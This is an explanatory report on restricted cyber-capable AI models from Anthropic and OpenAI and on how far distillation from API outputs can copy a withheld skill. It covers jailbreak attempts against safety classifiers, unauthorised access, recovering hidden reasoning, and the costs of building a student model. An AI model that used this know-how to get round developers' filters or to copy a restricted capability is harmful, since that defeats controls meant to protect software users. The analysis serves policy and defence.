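# Restricted AI Models and Distillation: How Long Limited Access Can Contain a Capability

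## What is a restricted model, and how can its outputs train another?

Capability gating is the practice of limiting who may use an AI model, or some of its abilities, because of the harm those abilities could do. In 2026 it became an ordinary part of how the leading American developers release their strongest models, mostly because of cybersecurity. A model that can find an unnoticed flaw in a large program is as useful to people who want to break into that program as it is to the people who maintain it. The wording of a request often doesn't show which the user intends. OpenAI pointed out in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) that someone who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in "my code" may mean to fix them or to exploit them. Developers have therefore set up restricted tiers, which are models, or versions of models with fewer safeguards, that only approved users can reach.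 Safeguards here include both the refusals that a developer trains into a model and the separate filters that screen requests and responses.

A restricted tier controls who can use a model, but it may not contain the model's capability, because the model's responses are text that can be used to train another model.

### Claude Mythos Preview and its successors

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview and its decision not to sell the model to the public. It gave access to the members of Project Glasswing, a programme for securing widely used software. The members were eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

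Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview because of what the model had done in the preceding weeks. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), it had found thousands of vulnerabilities unknown to the software's own developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old. The model had improved even more at writing exploits, the code an attacker needs to break in through a flaw. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had produced working exploits for a set of Firefox flaws twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced them 181 times. That comparison is Anthropic's own, and the independent developer Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, remarked that calling a model too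 dangerous to release is also good publicity. He still thought the caution was warranted, partly because maintainers of Linux and the data-transfer tool curl had begun to describe a flood of good AI-generated bug reports.

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, and Anthropic attributes its hacking skill to its general strength in coding and reasoning. There was no obvious hacking component to leave out, so Anthropic restricted the whole model, under terms that allow only cybersecurity work. The model's *System Card* (2026), which reports its safety tests, dates the first internal release to February 24, so the capability existed for at least six weeks before the announcement.

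Glasswing took in about 150 more organisations on June 2. On June 9 Anthropic released the next version as two products. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale, and Claude Mythos 5 went to the Glasswing members. Anthropic said at the launch that both are the same underlying model with different filters. Separate AI systems called classifiers screen requests to Fable 5. When they detect one that touches on cybersecurity, on biology and chemistry, or on attempts to copy the model, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user gets a notice. Anthropic lifted the cyber filters for Mythos 5. According to early figures, more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no such fallback, and in those sessions customers were in effect using Mythos 5.

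The restriction then depends on the filters. In Anthropic's tests they stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on offensive cyber tasks, but nobody in those tests tried to get round them. Outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours trying in a bug bounty and found no universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats the safeguards across the board. But the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short trial. Anthropic thinks such tricks are probably impossible to rule out, and aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale.

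The pairing continued after an interruption in June under a US export-control directive, and the current versions, Fable 5.2 and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, are again one model. Glasswing began by invitation only, but since October 6 people have been able to apply for access. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers. Individual researchers can apply for Defense Access with a government-issued photo ID. Red Team Access is for organisations that test systems by carrying out authorised attacks on them, and it allows up to 75 approved users per organisation. Specialized Access is for tests on systems such as power grids and interbank transfer systems, and it allows up to 25 users. Anthropic reviews applications for this tier with the US government.

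### OpenAI's trusted access

OpenAI opened Trusted Access for Cyber on February 5, 2026, two months before Glasswing. Under this program, OpenAI verifies who a user is and then relaxes the safeguards on models that the public can already use. In April it added GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with fewer restrictions, for the most thoroughly verified users. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic's much narrower rollout, reporting that OpenAI saw similar risks and wanted as many defenders as possible to have the tools.

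By May there were three levels of access. Anyone could use GPT-5.5 with ordinary safeguards, verified defenders could use the same model with looser filters, and a small group could use GPT-5.5-Cyber. In *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), OpenAI said it had trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less and did not expect it to beat GPT-5.5 on every cyber test.

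The August figures in OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) are clearer evidence that a good part of what the restricted tier offers is ability the public model already has behind its safeguards. OpenAI had by then renamed its tiers Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, and it gave Red users a new model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, built on the public GPT-5.6 Sol. On an internal set of advanced requests, such as developing chains of exploits, the Cyber model complied 95.0% of the time and Sol 1.5%. Most of that gap comes from Sol's refusals rather than a lack of skill. With its outer filters removed, Sol did better than the Cyber model on a hard exploit-writing test under standard settings, though the Cyber model did better on an easier one.

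The two companies' schemes have since become similar. Both now accept individuals at the lowest tier and reserve the highest for vetted organisations. OpenAI requires separate approval for its newest restricted model, GPT-6 Cyber, even from customers who already have Daybreak Red. It also forbids approved users to resell their access or pass it on.

### What a developer can hold back

A developer can withhold a model's weights, access to the whole model, or particular abilities of a model that is otherwise public.

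A model's weights, also called parameters, are the numbers set by training, and anyone who has a copy of them has the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Users can train it to stop refusing requests, and its developer cannot take it back. Anthropic and OpenAI do not publish the weights of any of the models above. Users instead send requests over the internet, usually through an API (an interface for programs), and get responses. A request and its response make up an exchange. Every exchange passes through systems that the developer controls or contracts for, so the developer can filter it or close the account that sent the request.

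Anthropic restricted the whole Mythos Preview model, so people outside Glasswing could collect exchanges only through an approved organisation. It restricted only certain abilities in Fable 5, and the public can collect exchanges on any subject that the filters let through.

In August, Anthropic added a narrower arrangement, described in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). A customer's security product runs Mythos 5 in the background and returns only a finished result, such as a suggested patch. The customer never writes a prompt, so they can't ask for an exploit. This limits misuse and also what anyone could collect as training data, since patches and alerts show only a small part of what the model can do.

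Anthropic believes that hacking skill grows out of general coding and reasoning. If so, Fable 5's public responses come from the same abilities that its cyber filters are meant to contain. It is an open question how much of the filtered skill another model could learn from the responses that the filters let through.

### How an answer becomes training data

Distillation is the training of one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The method is common and not improper in itself. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which accuses three Chinese laboratories of copying Claude, acknowledges that developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Mythos Preview's training data also included text that other models had generated.

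Suppose someone sends a strong model this question: a shop's revenue rose by 10% last year while its number of customers fell by 12%, so what happened to revenue per customer? The model divides 1.10 by 0.88, gets 1.25, and answers that revenue per customer rose by 25%. The sender saves the question and the answer as a pair. Later a weaker model receives the question and has to predict the saved answer one small piece of text (a token) at a time, while the training program adjusts its parameters so that the teacher's wording becomes a little more probable. This is supervised fine-tuning, further training in which a model learns to reproduce given example answers. In symbols, if x is the question and y₁ … yₙ are the successive tokens of the teacher's answer, training reduces

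−Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where P is the probability that the student assigns to the token the teacher actually wrote. The sum is large when the teacher's answer would have surprised the student and approaches zero as the student comes to predict it.

A student model learns almost nothing from one prompt-response pair. The fine-tuning set for Olmo 3, an openly documented model, held about 20 billion tokens. Nathan Lambert, who worked on it, gives that figure in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* He also distinguishes this everyday sense of distillation, training on a teacher's text, from an older technical one. In the technical version, which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described in 2015, the student learns to match the probabilities that the teacher assigns to all the possible next tokens, including the ones it did not choose. Each example then carries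 far more information, but the usual commercial interfaces do not give users those probabilities, so an outsider can train only on the text.

A student model can learn more from a reasoning trace, the step-by-step text that a model writes before its final answer, than from the answer alone. In the shop example, the line "1.10 divided by 0.88" is a miniature trace. A student trained on it can imitate the method instead of having to infer it from "25%". Developers often hide traces from users, and Lambert thinks Google probably stopped showing those of its Gemini models for fear of distillation.

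A teacher model can also help train a student without supplying answers to copy. Anthropic describes customers who had Claude write tens of thousands of tasks for reinforcement learning, in which a model makes its own attempts and is rewarded for those that score well. It also describes customers who had Claude score the attempts.

The student probably does not inherit the teacher's safeguards. Anthropic says this too, though it has an interest in the claim. Filters do not transfer because a classifier is a separate program on the developer's servers, and training on saved answers does not copy it, however many there are. The student might learn some trained refusals if they appear among the examples, but whoever assembles the examples can delete them.

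### Using a model and copying it

People tend to call two different failures of a restricted tier a leak. Someone without approval may get to use the model, as one group did with Mythos Preview through an Anthropic vendor, or someone may use the model's outputs to train a student model.

Unauthorised use of a restricted model ends when the intruder loses access. Anthropic can close an individual account or suspend a model for everyone, as it did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. The intruder keeps whatever they have already made, including any working exploits, but cannot use the model to make more.

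A student is out of reach. Its parameters sit on someone else's computers, and closing the accounts that supplied the training data changes nothing in them. If its developer publishes the weights, there is no longer even one party whom anybody could ask to stop. Against this, the intruder has the whole capability for a while, whereas a copy made from text may reproduce only part of it. (Stolen weights would combine the worst of both, a complete copy that no one can switch off.)

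### Delay and bought time

Few of those involved expect restricted access to last. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* argued that restricting release "only buys time", because rivals will build similar models themselves and Chinese companies have repeatedly caught up within months, partly through distillation. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have models of the same class within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI had said in February that open-weight models with strong cyber skills were coming soon.

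The phrase "buys time" conflates delay with bought time. Delay is the period during which a capability stays scarce, commonly measured as the lag between its first appearance in a closed model and its appearance in an open-weight one. Bought time is the part of the delay in which defenders actually reduce the harm the capability will do once it spreads. If a capability stays scarce for eight months but a hospital installs no fixes during that period, none of the delay counts as bought time for that hospital.

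Delay helps defenders only if flaws are fixed in the meantime. Someone has to confirm each flaw, tell the maintainers, write a patch and get it installed. By June, Anthropic held that these steps had replaced finding flaws as the bottleneck. Just Security observed that organisations were taking weeks or months to install patches long before Mythos. Schools, hospitals and utilities often run old systems for which no patch exists.

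Neither company's scheme resolves the conflict between restricting a model and getting it to the defenders who need it. Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced cyber tools, and every approval adds an account that someone could resell, steal or use to train a student model. Very strict limits may delay the capability's spread for longer, but also keep the model from people who could make use of the extra time. The value of capability gating therefore depends on how long a capability stays scarce despite leaks and rival development, and on how much of that period defenders spend getting fixes installed.

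## How much ability does distillation transfer, and what does it cost?

How long a restricted capability stays scarce depends partly on how much of it a student model can learn from the teacher's text and how much text that takes. Published results vary widely. On competition mathematics, one student closed as much as nine-tenths of the gap between its starting score and the teacher's. On tasks at a computer terminal, which resemble hacking more closely, another closed less than a fifth of the gap.

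### Matching probabilities and matching text

A developer who can see the teacher's next-token probabilities can train the student to match them. The usual measure of the mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the teacher gives token v the probability p(v) and the student gives it q(v), the divergence is

Σᵥ p(v) log [p(v) / q(v)]

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree, and it grows when the student gives too little probability to tokens that the teacher favours.

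In the shop example, suppose the next word to predict is the verb in "revenue per customer rose". The teacher gives 70% to "rose", 25% to "increased" and 5% to "fell". Before training, the student gives them 40%, 30% and 30%. The divergence, using natural logarithms, is about 0.26. Training to reduce it changes all three probabilities at once, raising "rose", sharply lowering "fell" and hardly changing "increased".

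An outside customer sees only the word the teacher produced, such as "rose". The loss on that token is −log 0.40, or about 0.92. Lowering it makes the student more likely to produce "rose", but this one answer doesn't show how the teacher ranked "increased" against "fell". That ranking emerges only over many answers. Averaged over them, the text loss approaches the KL divergence plus a constant, the teacher's own unpredictability, which the student cannot change. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, note that even a single token sampled from the teacher gives an unbiased estimate of the divergence. Training on text therefore has the same target but uses noisier data. According to *SODA* (2026), this is the standard way to distil proprietary models such as GPT-5 and Claude.

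### Fixed answers and graded attempts

A student model trained on a fixed set of teacher answers learns only from situations the teacher encountered. When it later works alone, it may make an early mistake that the teacher never made, and it won't have been trained to recover. Such mistakes can accumulate over a long task. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) gives this as a reason to get the teacher's guidance on situations the student itself reaches, rather than just collecting more demonstrations.

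In on-policy distillation, the student writes the attempts and the teacher grades them, usually token by token. A common grade is log [p(yₜ) / q(yₜ)], where p and q are the probabilities that the teacher and student gave to yₜ, the token the student wrote. If the student in the example wrote "fell", the grade would be log (0.05 / 0.30), about −1.8, and training would make that word less likely. "Rose" would get about +0.6. Reinforcement learning often gives one reward for a whole attempt, so the only feedback on a 4,000-token solution may be whether the result was right. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes the efficiency of on-policy distillation to this difference in feedback.

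The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), on a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, compares reinforcement learning with on-policy distillation. Both started from a model with 8 billion parameters that had already learned from fixed teacher answers and scored 55.0% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from a contest for strong American high-school students. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours (one GPU hour is one AI chip working for an hour), while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800. *Rethinking Offline On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reported a variant that does about as well as the ordinary on-policy method on mathematics and web-search tasks with roughly an eleventh of the GPU hours.

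The ordinary method requires the teacher's probabilities for text that the student wrote, so it suits developers who own the teacher. *IQuest-Q1* (2026), for instance, trained its model on grades from four of the developer's own expert models, one of which specialized in long coding and cybersecurity tasks.

Outsiders can approximate on-policy distillation, in which the student gets feedback on its own attempts. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes the general approach of collecting several teacher answers to a question and using them as the basis for feedback on the student's current attempts. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained a second model to distinguish the student's answers from the teacher's, and rewarded the student when its answers were classified as the teacher's. Their 14-billion-parameter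 student became comparable to its teacher, GPT-5-Chat, on a chat test. However, the test was judged by another language model, and a student trained to sound like its teacher should do well with such a judge whether or not it has the teacher's knowledge.

Outsiders may not lose much by training only on the teacher's fixed answers. Piskorz and colleagues distilled teachers with 8 billion parameters into students with 1 billion, using medical and scientific questions and an arithmetic puzzle, and changing only which model wrote the training text. The best average accuracy was 73% with the teacher's answers and 72% with the student's own attempts, though the student's attempts did help on harder versions of the puzzle. Most of these runs used the teacher's full probabilities, but the main findings held when the researchers estimated them from sampled tokens.

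### From copied style to copied reasoning

The first careful study of distillation from a commercial chatbot found that it mostly didn't work. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned open models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations, many of which users had posted online. In a blind comparison, about 70 crowd workers rated roughly 70% of the fine-tuned models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on tests of factual knowledge, coding and general problem-solving, the models did no better than before fine-tuning, and sometimes worse. Training on more conversations didn't help. The models had learned ChatGPT's confident tone and tidy layout, and the crowd workers had missed the models' errors.

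Two of the study's other findings matter more for restricted models. First, a larger base model improved scores steadily, while more imitation data did not. Second, a student trained on 6,000 ChatGPT-generated questions and answers about facts of the kind found in Wikipedia quickly approached ChatGPT's accuracy on such questions. Copying one dangerous skill from a restricted model is much easier than copying the whole model.

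By late 2024 the base models were far stronger and the teacher models produced long chains of reasoning. In *O1 Replication Journey*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2024) at Shanghai Jiao Tong University tried to distil OpenAI's o1 models, whose reasoning OpenAI hid, showing only a summary. According to *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024), the Shanghai team prompted the smaller model, o1-mini, to expand its summaries into something like the original reasoning. After fine-tuning on tens of thousands of these chains, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised in mathematics solved 13 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems, compared with 12 for o1-preview and 21 for o1-mini. The headline claim of *O1 Replication Journey*, that the student surpassed o1-preview, rests on a single problem, and the student was well behind o1-mini, its teacher.

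The same team also tested whether training on mathematics affected anything else. It selected about 5,000 samples that showed reflection and self-correction, translated them into Chinese, and used the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples to fine-tune a general Qwen model of the same size. Ratings of the model's answers to open-ended questions rose from 81.6 to 88.0 on one measure and from 77.2 to 87.2 on another. Its scores on three factual tests fell, in one case from 69.1% to 62.7%. The student had learned a way of working through a question but no new facts, which fits the findings of Gudibande and colleagues.

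In January 2025 the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, along with several smaller models distilled from it. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company fine-tuned Qwen and Llama models on 800,000 samples generated with R1, with no reinforcement learning afterwards. The distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, against 79.8% for R1. DeepSeek also trained a similar Qwen base of the same size with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning and no teacher, and that model scored 47.0%. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, the distilled model scored 57.2% and the model trained with reinforcement learning scored 40.2%. DeepSeek concluded that small models gain more from distillation than from reinforcement learning, and at lower cost.

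The claim about quality has not held up in general. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares DeepSeek's distilled model with a newer one that other researchers trained with reinforcement learning from the Qwen 32-billion-parameter base. The newer model averaged 93.6% on a set of reasoning tests, against 91.4% for DeepSeek's. A team with a good reinforcement learning recipe can therefore do without a teacher, at least in areas where a program can check the answers. The Qwen3 figures suggest that a teacher still saves much computation.

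### The share of the gap recovered

*s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025), released in the same month as R1, tested how little data distillation needs. The researchers collected 59,029 questions, most of them mathematical, and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking write a reasoning trace and an answer for each. They discarded badly formatted items and questions that either of two Qwen models could already solve, then drew 1,000 examples from 50 subject areas, favoring long traces. By their own grading, only 53.6% of the chosen answers were correct, but they kept the wrong ones because they wanted the student model to learn the process of reasoning. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the 1,000 examples took 26 minutes on 16 chips.

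The student's AIME 2024 score rose from 26.7% to 50.0%. The researchers then gave it extra computation at test time. Whenever the student was about to stop reasoning, they suppressed the stop and appended the word "Wait", which often led it to recheck its work. This raised its score to 56.7%, compared with the teacher's 60.0%.

A convenient way to compare such results is the share of the gap recovered:

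(student after − student before) / (teacher − student before)

For s1, this share is (50.0 − 26.7) / (60.0 − 26.7), or 70%, without the extra computation and (56.7 − 26.7) / (60.0 − 26.7), or 90%, with it. The 70% figure is a better guide to how much ability the training transferred, while the 90% figure is closer to what someone with the student model could do with it. Extra computation alone doesn't explain the result, since the base model fell short of s1 even when the researchers took a majority vote over as many as 64 of its answers.

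Both percentages are rough because the test has only 30 problems. The scores correspond to 8, 15, 17 and 18 correct answers, so one more or one fewer correct answer by the student changes the share of the gap recovered by ten points. The measure also covers only one test, and a student can recover most of the gap in contest mathematics but none in factual knowledge. For DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student, the measure gives about 86% if we use s1's starting score of 26.7%. This is approximate because that score belongs to a version of the base model with additional training. R1 was a much stronger teacher than Gemini Flash Thinking, and DeepSeek used 800 times as many examples.

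### Why a thousand examples can be enough

A thousand worked solutions are too few to teach a model mathematics from scratch. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that the trillions of tokens in the base model's original training already included a large amount of reasoning, and that fine-tuning only activated an existing ability. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) also concludes from the experiment that the ability was latent in the base model's weights.

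Their data offer some support for this. Training on all 59,000 examples gave 53.3%, against 50.0% for the chosen 1,000, but the uncertainty range runs from the full set being 13 points worse to 20 points better. If the examples themselves had supplied the ability, 59 times as many should have helped more clearly. The choice of examples did matter, since a random 1,000 reached only 36.7%.

The Qwen3 comparison supports the same conclusion. Before its last stage of training, the 8-billion-parameter model solved 55.0% of the AIME problems on a typical attempt and 90.0% at least once in 64 attempts. Reinforcement learning raised the first figure but not the second, so it made the model more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve. On-policy distillation raised both figures, though the second rose only to 93.3%.

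None of this applies if the base model lacks the underlying knowledge. In the 2023 experiments, training on 100,000 broad ChatGPT outputs did not improve factual accuracy. Gudibande and colleagues estimated that matching ChatGPT broadly from such a weak base model would take an imitation dataset much closer in size to the original training data. The number of answers an outsider needs therefore depends heavily on the base model available. An open-weight model that has learned a great deal about software and its flaws may need only a few thousand good examples of how to use that knowledge, while a weaker model might not reach the same ability even with millions.

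### Long tasks

A model can solve a contest problem in a single response, and a program can check the short answer. An agent is a model that works through a task by taking actions and reading the results. The alternating record of its commands and their results is called a trajectory. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes that distilling an agent requires whole coherent trajectories instead of single answers, which makes the data harder to collect.

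Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano (2026), in *CoT-Proxy*, distilled a closed OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, on two kinds of long task: operating everyday applications for a user (AppWorld) and fixing real faults in published software (SWE-bench Verified). OpenAI encrypts Luna's reasoning, so the researchers trained student models on Luna's actions and the short summaries of its reasoning that OpenAI's interface returns. They left empty the part of each example where the reasoning would normally go. Each training step also penalised the students for departing from their earlier behaviour on unrelated prompts. At test time, the students reasoned in their own words and then acted much as Luna would.

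The larger student, Qwen3-32B, went from 11.5% to 59.1% on AppWorld after training on 270 trajectories, three for each of 90 training tasks. The teacher scored 89.3%. On SWE-bench Verified, the student went from 5.8% to 35.2% after training on 2,970 trajectories, and the teacher scored 88.2%. The SWE-bench result comes from a single training run. When the researchers left out the summaries and trained on actions alone, the student still reached 44.4% on AppWorld and 27.8% on SWE-bench Verified.

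A stronger teacher model doesn't always produce a stronger student. *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) compared four teachers on the same command-line tasks, which were built from Stack Overflow questions, and collected 8,100 successful trajectories from each. The strongest teacher, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 69.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, while DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 39.3%. Yet training on DeepSeek's trajectories raised the student, Qwen3-32B, from 3.4% to 20.6%, while training on Opus's raised it to 15.5%.

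Yang and colleagues' explanation is that Opus takes shortcuts. It finished tasks in 3.8 turns on average, against 7.3 for DeepSeek, and seldom inspected a file before changing it. A strong model can often succeed this way, but a weak student that copies it will go wrong. Two further experiments support this explanation. When the researchers stopped training the student on DeepSeek's inspection steps, its score fell from 20.6% to 13.8%. When they told Opus to explore thoroughly before acting, its new trajectories produced a student that scored 19.5%. A restricted model's ordinary output may therefore be poor training material, but here a two-line instruction closed most of the gap in scores.

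| Experiment (students with 32 billion parameters) | Test | Before | After | Teacher | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muennighoff and colleagues | AIME 2024 | 26.7 | 50.0 | 60.0 | 70% |
| The same, with extra test-time computation | AIME 2024 | 26.7 | 56.7 | 60.0 | 90% |
| Kopiczko and colleagues | AppWorld | 11.5 | 59.1 | 89.3 | 61% |
| Kopiczko and colleagues | SWE-bench Verified | 5.8 | 35.2 | 88.2 | 36% |
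| Yang and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3.2 as teacher | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 3.4 | 20.6 | 39.3 | 48% |
| Yang and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 as teacher | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 3.4 | 15.5 | 69.4 | 18% |

More data of the same kind brings diminishing returns. Yang and colleagues used 15,300 DeepSeek trajectories, and the student reached 24.3%. Another group had trained the same base model on 490,500 trajectories, 32 times as many, and reached 27.4%.

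These figures probably understate what a large laboratory could do. Qwen3-32B dates from 2025 and is small compared with DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model with 685 billion parameters. A laboratory that trains models of that size would distil into a much better base model and could then continue with reinforcement learning.

### What limits a student

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, measured how the student's size, the amount of data and the teacher's quality interact. They trained models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens and fitted a formula for the student's loss, its average error in predicting ordinary text. Lower is better. With S for the student's loss and T for the teacher's, the formula is

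S = T + g · (A / N^α + B / D^β)^γ

where N is the number of parameters in the student, D is the number of tokens it trains on, and A, B, α, β and γ are positive constants fitted to the data. The bracket shrinks as the student grows or trains on more text, and with unlimited amounts of both the student matches the teacher. Increasing only one of them isn't enough. However much text a small student trains on, the term A / N^α stays where it was.

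The teacher's quality enters twice. A better teacher has a lower T, which helps the student directly. But it also raises g, which reflects how hard that teacher is to imitate:

g = T^(−c₀) · [1 + (T / (d₁U))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁f₁)

U is the loss the same student would reach if trained on the same amount of ordinary text without a teacher, and the remaining letters are again positive constants. The ratio T / U compares what the teacher has learned with what the student could learn by itself. As T falls, g rises. For a limited student, the rise in g eventually outweighs the fall in T, and a better teacher produces a worse student. Busbridge and colleagues call this the capacity gap. For a larger or longer-trained student, g multiplies a smaller bracket, so the student can make use of a better teacher. The teacher's size affects the student only through the teacher's loss.

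In the formula, the student's loss cannot fall below the teacher's, although some students in the experiments did beat their teachers. Ordinary training also caught up with distillation once the student had enough data or computation. Distillation saves resources only when the student's data or computation is below a threshold that depends on the student's size, and only if a suitable teacher already exists or will have other uses. An outsider who distils a commercial model always meets the second condition, since another company has paid for the teacher. Distillation gives the outsider a head start but does not raise the limit on what the student could eventually learn.

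All of these students started with no prior training and learned from the teacher's full probabilities, so the constants do not carry over to fine-tuning on an API's text, though the general pattern does seem to. DeepSeek trained Qwen students of four sizes on the same R1 samples, and their AIME 2024 scores rose with size, from 28.9% with 1.5 billion parameters to 55.5% with 7 billion, 69.7% with 14 billion and 72.6% with 32 billion. A capacity gap can't fully explain the poor results with Claude Opus 4.6 as the teacher, because a change of instructions made it a better teacher without making it any weaker.

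### What the data costs

Suppose a developer charges $25 per million output tokens. One million answers of 4,000 tokens each would total 4 billion tokens and cost $100,000. At $10 per million tokens, they would cost $40,000. A dataset the size of Olmo 3's, about 20 billion tokens, would cost $500,000 at the $25 price. These are small sums for a company that trains large models, and many other companies could afford them too.

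The calculation covers only the answers that end up in the training set. Kopiczko and colleagues ran the teacher 4,000 times on software tasks and kept the 2,970 runs that succeeded, which raises the cost of each usable run by about 35%. For s1, the researchers had to generate 59,029 answers before they could choose the 1,000 in the final set. At the assumed price and length, those 1,000 would cost $100, but generating all 59,029 would cost about $5,900.

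It also leaves out the cost of what the customer sends to the model. This hardly matters for single questions, but with an agent, the customer usually has to resend the record of earlier steps at every turn. If the record grows by 1,000 tokens a turn, a 30-turn run sends about 465,000 tokens in all, which can cost more than the output even at a discount for repeated text. Hidden reasoning also adds to the bill if the developer charges for tokens the customer never sees.

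Distillation also requires someone to supply the tasks and check the results. For their terminal experiments, Yang and colleagues collected about 36,000 Stack Overflow questions and had Claude Opus 4.6 turn them into tasks with tests and reference solutions. They then ran each task in its own container to confirm that the reference solution passed the tests. This work takes engineers as well as tokens. People whom the developer refuses to serve also have the expense of getting access.

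Training the student is comparatively cheap. Muennighoff and colleagues used 7 GPU hours to train on their 1,000 examples and 394 to train on the full 59,000. At the second rate, a million examples of similar length would take about 6,700 GPU hours, or about $20,000 at an assumed rental price of $3 an hour. Failed experiments would multiply that cost, and reinforcement learning afterwards could cost more than that.

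The largest omission by far is the cost of training the base model. Distillation still requires a base model, but a team can start from an open-weight one for free. The team can also reuse the teacher's answers. When a stronger open-weight base appears, it can train that model on the same answers without querying the teacher again. A former Alibaba engineer quoted in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report, described the attraction as getting repeated use out of one expensive query.

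## Can a student learn a skill that the teacher is not allowed to show?

In most distillation experiments, the student learns a skill that the teacher shows in its answers, such as mathematics from worked solutions or software repair from records of repairs. Claude Fable 5's hacking ability is harder to distil because of Anthropic's filters. An outsider could collect millions of the model's responses and get a lot of good code but no exploits.

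A student trained on a filtered public model's answers might not learn to hack, because nothing in the training data shows that skill. Or it might learn the general coding and reasoning ability that hacking depends on, and its developer might supply the rest through other training. In the first case, the filters protect the restricted skill from distillation as well as from direct misuse. In the second, they only prevent outsiders from copying the complete skill directly. The outcome depends largely on what the student had learned before it was trained on the teacher's answers.

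### Students that start from nothing

The clearest evidence that a student can fail to learn a withheld skill comes from research on unlearning, which aims to remove an ability from a trained model. The usual methods only suppress the ability, and a little fine-tuning brings it back. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested whether the ability also survives in a new model trained on the suppressed model's outputs.

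The researchers used very small models so that they could control all of the training data. One, with 100 million parameters, was trained on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean. Another was trained on the four operations of arithmetic. They suppressed Korean in the first model, and multiplication and division in the second. They then used each suppressed model as a teacher, training a randomly initialized student of the same design to match its next-token probabilities. Finally, they fine-tuned the teachers and students on the missing material and measured how quickly the ability returned.

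The teachers quickly relearned suppressed skills such as Korean. Their students took much longer, in some cases nearly as long as a model that had never seen the material. How thoroughly the skill was suppressed seemed to matter. In arithmetic, the students that learned the skill most easily came from a teacher that still solved 6.8% of the removed problems, compared with 1.3% for a better-suppressed one.

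Another experiment by Lee and colleagues shows how much this depends on the student. They gave two students the same teacher, a model that had never learned Korean. One student started with random parameters and the other already knew Korean. Both learned to match the teacher's outputs almost perfectly, on Korean text as well as English. But when the researchers fine-tuned both students on Korean for 500 steps, the one that had originally known the language improved much faster. Imitating the teacher had hidden that student's Korean without erasing it.

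The researchers also tried starting points in between. They mixed a suppressed model's parameters θ with random noise N,

(1 − α)θ + αβN

and then repaired the damaged model by distillation. Here α sets how much of the old model to destroy, and β scales the noise. The more they destroyed, the longer relearning took and the more the repair cost. They applied a mild version (α = 0.25, with no noise) to Gemma 2, an open-weight Google model with about 2 billion parameters. This made hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity harder to recover, but the model's score on a general knowledge test fell by almost 5%.

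An outsider who distils a commercial model usually starts from a capable open-weight base, so their student is much like the one that already knew Korean. The teachers in these experiments had lost the skill or never had it, whereas Fable 5 has it in full and uses the same parameters to write ordinary code. The experiments therefore give a developer reason to expect that a student with none of the skill won't learn it from a teacher that lacks it, but little reassurance about a student that already has part of it.

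### Kimi K3's uneven profile

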